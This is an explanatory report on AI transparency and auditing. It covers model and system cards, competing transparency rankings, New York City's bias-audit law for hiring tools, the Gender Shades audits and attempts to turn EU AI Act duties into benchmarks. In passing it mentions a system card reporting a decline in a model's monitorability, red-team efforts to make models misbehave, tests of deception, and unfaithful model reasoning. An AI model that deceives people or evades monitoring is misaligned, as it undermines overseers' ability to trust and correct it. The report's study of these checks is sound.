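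Ten cards is a small sample, but a larger one gives a similar picture. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, examined 100 cards on Hugging Face. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and test results. About 65% mentioned safety testing, often superficially, and about 20% mentioned interpretability. If the true share for interpretability is 20%, a random sample of ten cards would include none that mention it about one time in ten, so the two findings are compatible. Readers also have trouble finding the information that cards do contain, because developers put information on how to use a model under 97 different section names.

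The largest developers now publish much longer documents, often called system cards. According to tairc's *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, a US government agency uses this term for disclosures about a whole AI system, which may combine several models and other components. Software testers at Workroom Productions (2026) counted six pages of assessments in the June 2024 card for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and more than 200 pages in the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. The later card includes an analysis by a psychologist.

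These documents differ in emphasis as well as length. Mamirov and colleagues compared five from 2025. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 reported the most extensive safety testing, including attempts by several outside organisations to make the model misbehave. Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 gave the most detail on risks from models that act on their own. Meta's for Llama 4 focused more on environmental impact and how to adapt the model. Each company chose its own topics and tests, so a reader who wants to know which model deceives people least cannot look up the same figure in all five.

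Free Systems' *Model Cards* tries to make such comparisons easier. It condenses 28 cards from nine developers, up to September 2026, into something like trading cards, partly so that readers can spot gaps in what companies report. The GPT-6 Astra card is about 28,000 words long, which takes around two hours to read. Kroll and colleagues' warning that a mass of documents can hide risks applies here, but OpenAI also reported the decline in Astra's monitorability in this card, and a six-page card would probably have left that out.

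A longer system card is no more independent than a short one, because the developer still picks the tests, runs most of them and decides which results to publish. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, argues that system cards have become part of how companies answer to the public for their models, even where the public lacks the evidence that mattered most to the release decision.

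Long cards can also omit basic facts. Wan and colleagues found that many companies that publish a card or technical report still do not disclose details such as the model's size or architecture. Google and OpenAI earned none of the four points for this information.

### Why xAI leads one ranking and comes last in another

The *AI Transparency Atlas*, published in the same month as the third edition of the index, also scores developers, but its results look very different. xAI tied for last place in that edition with 14 out of 100, but was among the leaders in the Atlas with about 80%, alongside Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta. Meta's scores also differ, since it had 31 in the index.

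Mamirov and colleagues score documentation in eight sections with different weights. Safety evaluation counts for 25% of the total, and critical risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, count for 20%. Software searches the web for public documents on each topic. Three language models then label the topic as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and the majority label is used. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3.

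The index team scored xAI on Grok 3, whereas Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the card for the later Grok 4.1. xAI earned no points for risks or mitigations on Grok 3, but the Grok 4.1 card concentrates on refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous uses. xAI may well have improved its documentation between the two models, but that could explain only a small part of the gap. If xAI had earned all ten of the index's points for risks and mitigations, its total would have risen from 14 to 24, still two points below Alibaba's.

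Most of the disagreement comes from what each score counts. The index has 34 upstream indicators, and xAI earned at most three of them. Another 19 cover how much people use a model, what effects it has and how the company monitors it after release, and xAI earned none. More than half the index therefore covers topics on which xAI disclosed almost nothing. The Atlas has no section on usage statistics or incident reporting. Training data counts for 15% of its total, and hardware, software and energy for 5%, so a developer could disclose nothing about any of these and still score 80%.

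The standard of evidence may also matter. The index team tried using an AI agent to search for information on the six companies that had not written reports. On average, the agent found information that people had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that people had found on eight. Some of what it found only looked relevant, and the team often needed expert knowledge to tell. In the Atlas, language models make that judgement, so they may sometimes give credit for passages that only look relevant. For xAI, the index team used the agent's findings as well as its own, so a careless search is unlikely to explain the company's low score.

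Mamirov and colleagues defend their method by arguing that it uses only what an outside auditor could find and does not rely on companies to cooperate. That is an advantage when most companies refuse to write reports. However, the index team publishes the reports it receives, so auditors can also see anything a company tells the team.

The Atlas is more useful than the index to a hospital checking whether a developer has reported on its model's tendency to make things up, but less useful to a novelist trying to find out whether her books are in the training data. Neither score shows that a model is honest. In the Atlas, a developer earns up to four points for documenting tests of deception, whether or not the model deceived anyone.

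### Criticisms of the index

Within days of the first edition's release, EleutherAI, a research group known for releasing open models, objected that the index measured how well a company had documented a commercial product rather than how transparent its foundation model was. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote the critique, defined transparency as "openness in good faith" and complained in Lambert (2023) that the index used a definition that suited technology companies.

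Several of the 2025 indicators make sense only for a business, such as the one on which five enterprises use the model most. The team also excludes non-profit and academic developers because their practices differ from those of companies, so a university that published all its data, code and weights would not appear in the ranking.

Wan and colleagues reply to part of this criticism by distinguishing "transparency", meaning public access to information, from "openness", meaning public access to at least a model's weights. Their results suggest that the distinction is useful. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta have open models but scored between 26 and 32, while Writer came second with a closed model. Somebody who downloads a model can study its behaviour closely without learning what data its developer used. Companies with open models still scored higher on average. The five with downloadable flagship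 models averaged 50, compared with 35 for the other eight, and the top scorer in all three editions had an open model. The 2025 edition also moved towards the critics' position in one respect, since a company now has to publish its code and prompts to get a point for tests that outsiders can reproduce.

Another objection is that a company can earn credit by disclosing bad practice. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an indicator for whether a developer discloses the wages it pays to the people who prepare its data. A company that discloses very low wages would score higher on this indicator than one that pays generously but keeps its wages private.

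This is the right result for a measure of disclosure. Wan and colleagues present the index as a measure of transparency, which they value as a means to other ends, and they do not claim that it measures safety or fairness. Workers, journalists and customers can act on published wages. Only tests of how models behave can show whether developers with high scores have safer models.

The index's equal weighting is harder to defend. Mamirov and colleagues argue that treating every item as equally important hides the gaps that matter most for safety, and the index's figures support this. OpenAI's total is less than half of Writer's, but OpenAI earned seven of the ten points for risks and mitigations, while Writer earned four. On those topics alone, OpenAI ties with Anthropic for second place, behind IBM.

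Any other set of weights would also be open to dispute, because a copyright lawyer and a biosecurity expert need different information. Wan and colleagues publish results by topic, so readers can apply their own weights, but news reports and company announcements tend to quote the total score.

Companies can also raise their scores without changing their models, as AI21 Labs did when it gained 19 points during the few weeks companies had to respond to their provisional scores. IBM, the top scorer, copied the format of the team's sample answers almost every time. Michael Power's remark about making things auditable fits this fairly well, though the team wanted clear answers in a standard form. The Stanford institutions behind the index have partnerships with IBM and Google. Wan and colleagues disclose this and state that it did not affect the scores, and Google's score of 41 gives no reason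 to doubt them.

The index has had some success in getting companies to disclose more. An earlier study of 16 companies that had made voluntary commitments to the White House found that 11 had published nothing by the end of 2024 on how they protected their models' weights from theft. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies had published something on this. The two groups of companies differ, but Wan and colleagues report that some companies made new disclosures because of the index. Google and Anthropic were among the eight, although both refuse to answer other questions, Google partly on security grounds and Anthropic to protect its competitive position. The result is useful to anyone worried about stolen models, but it shows only that the companies have described their defences, not whether those defences work.

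Other indicators matter even to people with no interest in safety. The team asks whether companies tell users that their conversations are used to train models, and what happens to that data if a user wants it deleted. Wan and colleagues found that the privacy policies of Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI do not explain whether or how a deletion request removes a user's data from the training set.

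## New York City's bias-audit law for hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of software that scores or screens people for jobs and promotions, and it makes publication compulsory. By contrast, most of the companies contacted for the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2025 declined to write a report and faced no penalty. The city enacted the law in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The audits measure the software's behaviour by counting how many people from each group it favours.

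### What the law requires

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The guidance in NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) sets out three duties for an employer that uses a covered tool:

1. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year.
2. The employer must publish a summary of the latest audit, including the number of applicants in each group, how each group fared, and where the data came from.
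3. At least 10 business days before using the tool, the employer must tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so, and which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses.

Breaking the law can cost $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law places the duties on the employer, even though most employers rent their tools from a software company. The auditor must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the software company, but doesn't need a licence or approval from the city.

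The notice must explain how to request an accommodation required by other laws, such as one for a disability. Everyone else can avoid the tool only by not applying, unless the employer chooses to offer an alternative.

### The impact ratio

The main figure in every audit is the impact ratio. For a tool that decides who advances to the next stage, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who advance. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined.

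The table shows results for an invented tool that screens 600 applicants for a call centre. It includes only two racial groups to keep the example short.

| Group | Applied | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 300 | 130 | 43.3% | 1.00 |
| Men | 300 | 130 | 43.3% | 1.00 |
| Black applicants | 200 | 80 | 40% | 0.89 |
| White applicants | 400 | 180 | 45% | 1.00 |
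| Black women | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.60 |
| Black men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 200 | 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White men | 200 | 80 | 40% | 0.80 |

Under the long-standing "four-fifths rule", US regulators generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths (0.8) of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice puts a group at a disadvantage. The invented tool passes on sex and on race separately but fails on the two combined, because the ratio for Black women is 0.60. Auditors who checked only the ratios for women and for Black applicants would have missed this.

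The rule is only a rule of thumb, as the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has said. It doesn't account for sample size. If three of 10 Black women and five of 10 Black men had advanced, the ratio would also be 0.60, but the gap could easily be due to chance.

Some tools give each applicant a score and let the employer choose the cutoff. The auditor then replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and 70 of those are men, the selection rates are 14% for men and 6% for women, and the ratio is 0.43. The employer could still comply by publishing the 1.00 figure. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, criticise the median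 as unrealistic for this reason and recommend measuring disparities at every point in the range of scores.

### A poor ratio, and what a good one leaves out

The city does not set a minimum impact ratio, so an employer can keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.30. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection confirms in its guidance that Local Law 144 does not require employers to respond to an audit's findings in any particular way. Employers' duties under the law concern the audit, the summary and the notice.

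A poor ratio may still have consequences under other laws that prohibit discrimination. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* describes a state law of December 2025 that expressly allows claims over practices with a discriminatory effect, whatever the employer intended. To defend such a practice, an employer needs specific evidence that it relates to the job, is a business necessity, and has no less discriminatory alternative. Federal policy has moved the other way, as it has on lending. A presidential order of April 2025 told agencies to give low priority to cases based on discriminatory effect, and the EEOC removed its guidance on AI the same year. Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) stresses, however, that federal discrimination law still applies to automated decisions.

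A tool can have a good impact ratio and still choose badly. Software that tossed a coin for each applicant would have impact ratios close to 1 in any large sample, but its choices would have no relation to who could do the job. To check whether a tool chooses well, somebody would have to compare its scores with how well people later performed, which the city does not require. Conversely, the ratio for a tool that tests a skill the job needs might fall below 0.8 because applicants from one group had less chance to learn that skill.

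The required audit also leaves out age, disability and pregnancy, all long-standing grounds of discrimination in hiring. It covers only one tool at a time, so its results will still look good if a company's interviewers reject most of the women whom a fair tool lets through.

### 391 employers and 18 reports

Five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators act as job seekers and look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

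Those figures seem very low, given how many employers use software to sort applications. But nobody can tell from them how many employers broke the law, because an employer must publish an audit only if its tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test in three situations:

- The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
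- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, such as a manager's opinion.

Suppose two employers rent the same tool. The first bases its decision 50% on the tool's score, 25% on a test and 25% on a reference. The second gives the score 30% and the test and reference 35% each. Only the first needs an audit, provided the second never uses the score to overrule anyone. Neither a researcher nor someone who applies to both companies can see these weights.

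The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2022) had objected to this wording while the rules were still in draft, warning that they would narrow the law further and defeat its purpose.

An outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law, a situation for which Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance." The employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool is not covered, or may never have heard of the law. It may also have commissioned an audit, disliked the result and kept it private, or have sent its notices by email, which the law allows. Researchers can therefore count the employers that visibly comply but not the ones that violate the law.

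Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. At $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit that relies on a published audit could cost much more. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports Wright and colleagues collected, 96% were above 0.8. That could mean that hiring tools are mostly fair, or that employers with worse results didn't publish them.

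### What 116 audits could not show

Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city keeps no central register, so the search took hundreds of hours. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. Only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies had an audit among them.

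In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding that 96% of ratios were above 0.8, because one audit contains many ratios. If an audit has 20 ratios and each has an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, the chance that at least one does is 56%. As with the invented call-centre tool, all the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

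The reports had more serious problems than low ratios, and the first was their data. Three quarters used historical data, meaning records of real applicants. Another 16% used test data, which the law allows if there are too few real records, and the source of the rest was unclear. The city sets no standard for test data. One auditor generated applicants' scores at random, which produces ratios near 1 whatever the tool does. Another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate.

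Historical data can mislead too, because an auditor may pool records from many employers that use the same tool. An employer can legally rely on a pooled audit if it contributed some records or is using the tool for the first time. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that the reports JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on tools from the vendor HireVue contained many identical results and probably shared the same underlying analysis. Pooling may explain this, but a JetBlue applicant cannot tell from the company's report how much of the data came from JetBlue.

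The biggest problem was missing demographic data. Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and the city forbids auditors to guess. Auditors leave these people out of the ratios and report how many there were. They left out some applicants for this reason in 83% of the audits, and in several they left out far more people than they included.

To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates a group could have if all the missing applicants belonged to it:

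selected / (applied + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

Here x is the number of missing applicants. The lower limit applies if the tool rejected all of them, and the upper limit if it selected all of them. Suppose 60 more people had applied to the invented call centre without stating their race. The selection rate for Black applicants, 80 out of 200, could then be as low as 80 out of 260 (31%) or as high as 140 out of 260 (54%). Dividing by the 45% rate for white applicants gives an impact ratio between 0.68 and 1.20, instead of the 0.89 in the table.

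When Gerchick and colleagues did this for the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This is an extreme case, since the missing applicants will rarely all belong to one group. The figure fell to 28% if they were spread across the groups in the same proportions as the other applicants. Even so, many employers that appear to pass may have ratios below 0.8.

Some reports also omitted facts that the law requires. In 86% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date the employer started using the tool. They found a 2024 audit to follow only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although an employer that keeps using a tool needs a new audit every year. More often, the reports followed the rules but were still uninformative.

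Companies still made large claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", in a report that did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where demographic data were missing for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that firm with a failing result. An employer that commissions such a report and changes nothing comes close to symbolic compliance, though it may believe the result.

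### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcing the law. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and whether companies had posted the results properly.

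The department had a formal workbook for such reviews and an agreement with the city's technology office for expert help. It used neither when deciding whether these companies had broken the rules.

The department also relied mainly on complaints, and received few. The Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 helpline, posing as people with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Even if the helpline worked perfectly, applicants would struggle to complain about software they do not know an employer is using.

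The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to depend on complaints. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking of complaints, more use of the technology office and closer checks on the audits. But it would not research why complaints were so rare, set up a process to find violations without them, or fully investigate all the potential violations that the Comptroller's staff had identified. (Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement.)

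The department was right about its resources. Its commissioner at the time had already told the city council that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new money for the task (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The department's claim about compliance is much weaker, because all 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit. The sample therefore excluded employers that should have published one and did not. Even among the companies in the sample, the Comptroller's staff found plenty to question.

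### Enforcement in 2026

The department has since become far more active, though mostly under other laws. *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), a November briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, describes the first ten months of Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, as the department's commissioner. In September he announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, and a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash over its treatment of delivery workers. In October the department proposed a rule that would stop companies from escaping liability under consumer-protection law by blaming their technology.

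WilmerHale's briefing advises employers to list their automated hiring tools, but it describes only the duties under Local Law 144 and cites no case. Because the briefing is meant to warn companies about aggressive enforcement, it would probably have mentioned a large penalty under the law if there had been one. The new division could supply the expertise that the department lacked, but it cannot tell from a website how much weight an employer privately gives a score, so the department would have to ask for that information.

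Other places have borrowed only parts of the law. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes a Connecticut law, due to take effect in October 2027, that requires detailed notices to applicants but no bias audit. Courts there may still consider an employer's anti-bias testing in a lawsuit. Illinois has gone further and, since January 2026, has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, so an employer cannot comply just by publishing a bad audit result.

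### Gender Shades and the companies it named

Companies did improve their products after an earlier audit, which tested software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In 2017, the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++ for their paper *Gender Shades* (2018). They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

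Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added Amazon and Kairos, two companies the first study had not named.

| Company | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
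| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5% |

These error rates are out of date. IBM gave up general-purpose face-analysis software in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire its gender feature. The study is still useful as a rare case in which researchers measured the same products before and after a public audit.

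The timing suggests that the audit helped. All three named companies released new versions within months, and their largest improvements were for darker-skinned women, the group the first study had highlighted. In 2018, Amazon and Kairos, which that study had not named, had error rates similar to those of the named companies a year earlier. If the whole industry had been improving, Amazon should have improved too.

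But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved from an even worse start. The named companies' error rates for darker-skinned women also had the most room to fall. IBM said in early 2018 that it had already spent months developing a more accurate product. Buolamwini and Gebru told the companies their results before publishing them, so the private warning may have mattered as much as the publicity. The audit most likely sped up work that some of the companies would have done eventually, but the study cannot show by how much.

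The second test used the same photographs as the first, which show well-lit politicians facing the camera. A company could have tuned its product for pictures like these without improving it as much for, say, a teenager in a dark street.

Buolamwini and Gebru chose which products to test, and no company could opt out by deciding that it was not covered, as employers in New York can. They used the same photographs for every product, so a buyer could compare the results directly. They knew the correct answer for each photograph, whereas a hiring audit has no record of who deserved to advance. A company told that its software misjudges a third of darker-skinned women knows what to fix, but an employer with an impact ratio of 0.60 cannot tell from that figure whether its tool, its applicant pool or the job itself is responsible, and Local Law 144 does not require the employer to find out.

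## The EU AI Act: turning legal duties into tests

New York's hiring law requires employers to publish a figure but doesn't set a minimum for it. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, goes further and requires some systems to perform well. It doesn't specify how well or how to measure performance, so standards bodies and researchers are trying to turn its wording into tests.

The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include AI used for purposes the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring, school admissions and policing, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. If the invented lender bought its credit model from a software company, that company would be the provider and the lender the deployer.

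### Who owes what to whom

| Source of the duty | Who owes it | To whom | What they must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployers | Instructions for use, and a design that lets deployers interpret the output |
| Article 15 | Provider of a high-risk system | No particular recipient | An appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Provider of a high-risk system | Regulators and any outside assessor | A technical file on the system's purpose, design, data, tests and risks |
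| Article 50 | Providers and deployers, whether or not the system is high-risk | People who interact with AI or see its output | A notice that they are dealing with AI, and marks or labels on generated content |
| Article 86 | Deployer of most of the listed high-risk systems | A person whom a decision seriously affects | On request, an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
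| Code of practice for general-purpose models | Developers that sign its transparency chapter | The EU's AI Office, national authorities, and companies that build on the model | A completed form on the model's design, training, computing power and energy use |

A company meets the duties on the technical file and the model form by writing accurate documents and giving them, on request, to anyone entitled to them. Neither document has to be public.

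Article 15 covers performance but sets no minimum score. The provider must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state in its instructions what that level is and how it was measured. The lender's supplier could therefore choose a flattering measure, such as accuracy across all applicants, even if most of the system's errors concern people who have recently moved.

Article 13 has elements of both. The provider can write the instructions, but nobody can tell from them alone whether a loan officer can interpret the model's output. Verma and colleagues point out that the Act does not prescribe a technique for making a system explainable.

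The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers decisions a person makes based on a system's output, as well as fully automated ones. It applies only where other EU law, such as the GDPR's rules on credit scores, does not already provide such a right.

### Assessment by the provider itself

A provider must assess a high-risk system before selling it. For nearly all the uses the Act lists, Article 43 lets the provider do this itself. It checks its own quality-management system, examines its own technical file, and confirms that it developed the system as the file describes. It then signs a declaration that the system conforms to the Act, adds the CE mark used on many European products, and in most cases registers the system in an EU database.

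The makers of credit-scoring and hiring software can both assess their own systems. The main exception among the listed uses is biometrics, such as facial recognition, where providers may assess themselves only if they have applied the relevant official standards. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent assessor approved by a member state. Medical devices and similar products go through their existing approval procedures, many of which also involve a notified body. Verma and colleagues describe notified bodies as evaluating systems for hiring and education too, but Article 43 does not give them that role.

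The European Commission asks the European standards organisations to write the official standards, known as harmonised standards. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators must presume that a system that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. This is called the presumption of conformity. Providers may ignore the standards, but they must then demonstrate compliance some other way.

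The standards may therefore matter more than the Act's own wording. If a standard defined "appropriate" accuracy for credit models as a certain error rate on a certain test, most providers would aim for that rate. If it required only a documented procedure for choosing a test, providers could earn the presumption of conformity by documenting one. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) tried to work out what an assessor could check while the responsible committee was still drafting the standards. Two of the drafts they mention cover risk management and quality management, which are largely about how a company organises its work.

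### From Article 13 to eight checks

Buscemi and colleagues group the duties for high-risk systems under 11 headings. Seven come from ethics guidelines that an EU expert group published in 2019, and the other four are quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. They break these headings into 48 narrower requirements and attach 66 checks. Each check is either a "control", which looks for a safeguard such as a procedure or a document, or a "test", which measures what the system does under set conditions. They label 53 of the checks as controls and 13 as tests.

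Transparency, which they base on Article 13, has four narrower requirements and eight checks.

| Requirement | What the assessor checks | Type | What the assessor looks at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | The system explains its outputs understandably, using a recognised method such as feature attribution | Test | The system's explanations |
| Explainability | Visual tools highlight the relevant parts of the input | Test | The system's heatmaps |
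| Traceability | The provider maintains a model card | Control | A document |
| Traceability | Datasheets describe where the data came from and what they contain | Control | A document |
| Disclosure | Users learn that they are dealing with AI | Control | A notice in the product |
| Disclosure | The provider discloses limits and assumptions | Control | Text supplied with the product |
| Disclosure | The system communicates known risks and uncertainties | Control | Messages or text in the product |
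| Interpretability for users | Plain language explains the technical terms | Control | Text in the product |

Two of the checks require a document to exist. Four require the product to contain certain information, which an assessor can confirm by using the product, though a few paragraphs of standard text might satisfy all four. Only the two explainability checks test how the system explains its outputs.

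Even those two do not require the explanation to be faithful. A lender's software that always blamed debt could pass the first if it used a recognised method and produced readable reasons. The second depends on what "relevant" means. If the assessor expects the highlighted area to look medically sensible, guided backpropagation might pass with an attractive outline that has little to do with the model, while an accurate map of the biased pneumonia model would fail because it highlighted bones. That failure would usefully expose the model's bad reasoning, but it would not measure the quality of the map.

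An assessor could run a stronger check by applying the rerun test from the invented lender's scores and requiring the stated reason to be the most influential one in, say, 90% of refusals. Neither the Act nor Buscemi and colleagues set such a threshold, though Buscemi and colleagues intend their list as a starting point that regulators and industries can extend.

They tried the list on a system from Scania, the Swedish truck manufacturer, that looks for cyberattacks in the data passing between a vehicle's components. For explainability, they used SHAP to show which features of the traffic contributed to each alert, along with logical rules that engineers can read. Other checks led them to test the system under heavy simulated traffic and with invented attacks. Feature attribution has looked most useful in settings like this one, where the engineers who read the explanations can change the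 model.

The published results list activities but no measurements. One entry records that the team tested the system with synthetic attacks but omits how many attacks the system caught. Several others describe work still to do, such as a notice telling drivers that the AI is active. The exercise shows that an engineering team can organise its evidence around the Act's requirements, but not whether this system would stop an attack or what detection rate would count as appropriate.

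### COMPL-AI: from a principle to a number

*COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier and more numerical attempt to turn the Act's duties into tests for large language models. The researchers, from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI, stress that their scores have no legal standing.

COMPL-AI starts from six ethical principles in the Act's preamble, finds the articles that correspond to each, and chooses existing benchmarks for them. It converts every result to a score between 0 and 1, where higher is better. It then averages the scores for each requirement, then for each principle, then overall, with equal weights because the Act does not rank its requirements.

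Interpretability is an example of how much a test can differ from the principle behind it. Article 13 requires that deployers be able to interpret a system's output. Guldimann and colleagues found no practical way to interpret the inner workings of a large language model, so they instead measured calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

Suppose a model answers 100 trivia questions. It is 90% confident in 60 of its answers and gets 45 of them (75%) right, a gap of 15 points. It is 60% confident in the other 40 and gets 24 of them (60%) right, so there is no gap. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers: 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 points, or 0.09. Subtracting this from 1 would give an interpretability score of 0.91.

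This information is useful because a deployer can send low-confidence answers to a person for checking. But it does not show why the model gave an answer. It is closer to NIST's fourth principle, which covers the limits of a system's knowledge, than to explanation. Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge that calibration misses some aspects of interpretability, though a buyer who sees only the label might not know this.

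The Act also obliges developers of general-purpose models to document their models' capabilities and limitations. COMPL-AI scores this duty with tests of general knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and coding, which measure how well the model performs rather than how well it is documented, and counts the result towards transparency. A developer that published its model's poor coding results would comply with the duty but get a low score, while a secretive developer with a better model would score well.

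The test for Article 50 is closer to the legal text. It measures how often a model correctly denies being human across 74 questions, some of them misleading. This is a good test of whether a model lies about what it is. But the legal duty is to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, which a clear on-screen notice could do even if the model failed the test.

### What COMPL-AI could not test, and what it found

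Guldimann and colleagues did not score explainability because they judged that no adequate tool existed for explaining a language model's output or measuring the quality of an explanation. They cited Turpin's work on unfaithful reasoning as a reason not to rely on the model's own account. They also had no benchmark for corrigibility, meaning how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome, and found nothing in the principle of human oversight that they could test on a model by itself. They could not examine the suitability of training data because the developers had not released it. Their own tool gives developers a form to fill in for energy use and the general description of a model.

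Some of the tests that did exist gave every model the same score. Every model scored 0 for traceability because none came with a built-in watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-made. Every model scored 1 for protecting personal data because the test could not detect that any of them had memorised it, which is weak evidence that they had not. INSAIT later acknowledged that privacy and copyright remain difficult to benchmark.

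The table shows six of the 12 models tested. Some figures for the two closed models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, come from published reports or leave out tests that Guldimann and colleagues could not run.

| Model | Overall | Robustness and safety | Privacy and data | Transparency | Fairness | Society and environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
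| Claude 3 Opus | 0.82 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3-70B | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2-70B | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Yi-34B | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.98 |

All these models are long out of date, so the results are now useful mainly for understanding the method. The overall scores range only from 0.72 to 0.84, partly because every model gets nearly full marks on two of the five principles. On the other three, GPT-4 Turbo averages 0.74 and Mistral-7B 0.55. Models with the same overall score can also differ in ways a buyer would care about. Llama 2-70B and Yi-34B both score 0.75 overall, but Yi-34B scores higher on robustness and much lower on transparency.

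The tests showed that the smaller models handled changes in wording and hostile prompts poorly, and that no model did well on fairness. These findings came from observing the models, and a reader could not have got them from a technical file.

A later project, *AIReg-Bench* (2025), had legal experts read descriptions of AI systems and judge whether each one broke particular articles of the Act. Language models then tried to reproduce the experts' verdicts. Such a tool could help a small regulator review thousands of files. But it would also make fluent, misleading files a greater concern, because models have accepted well-written but wrong technical analysis before, as in the code-security experiment by Li and colleagues.

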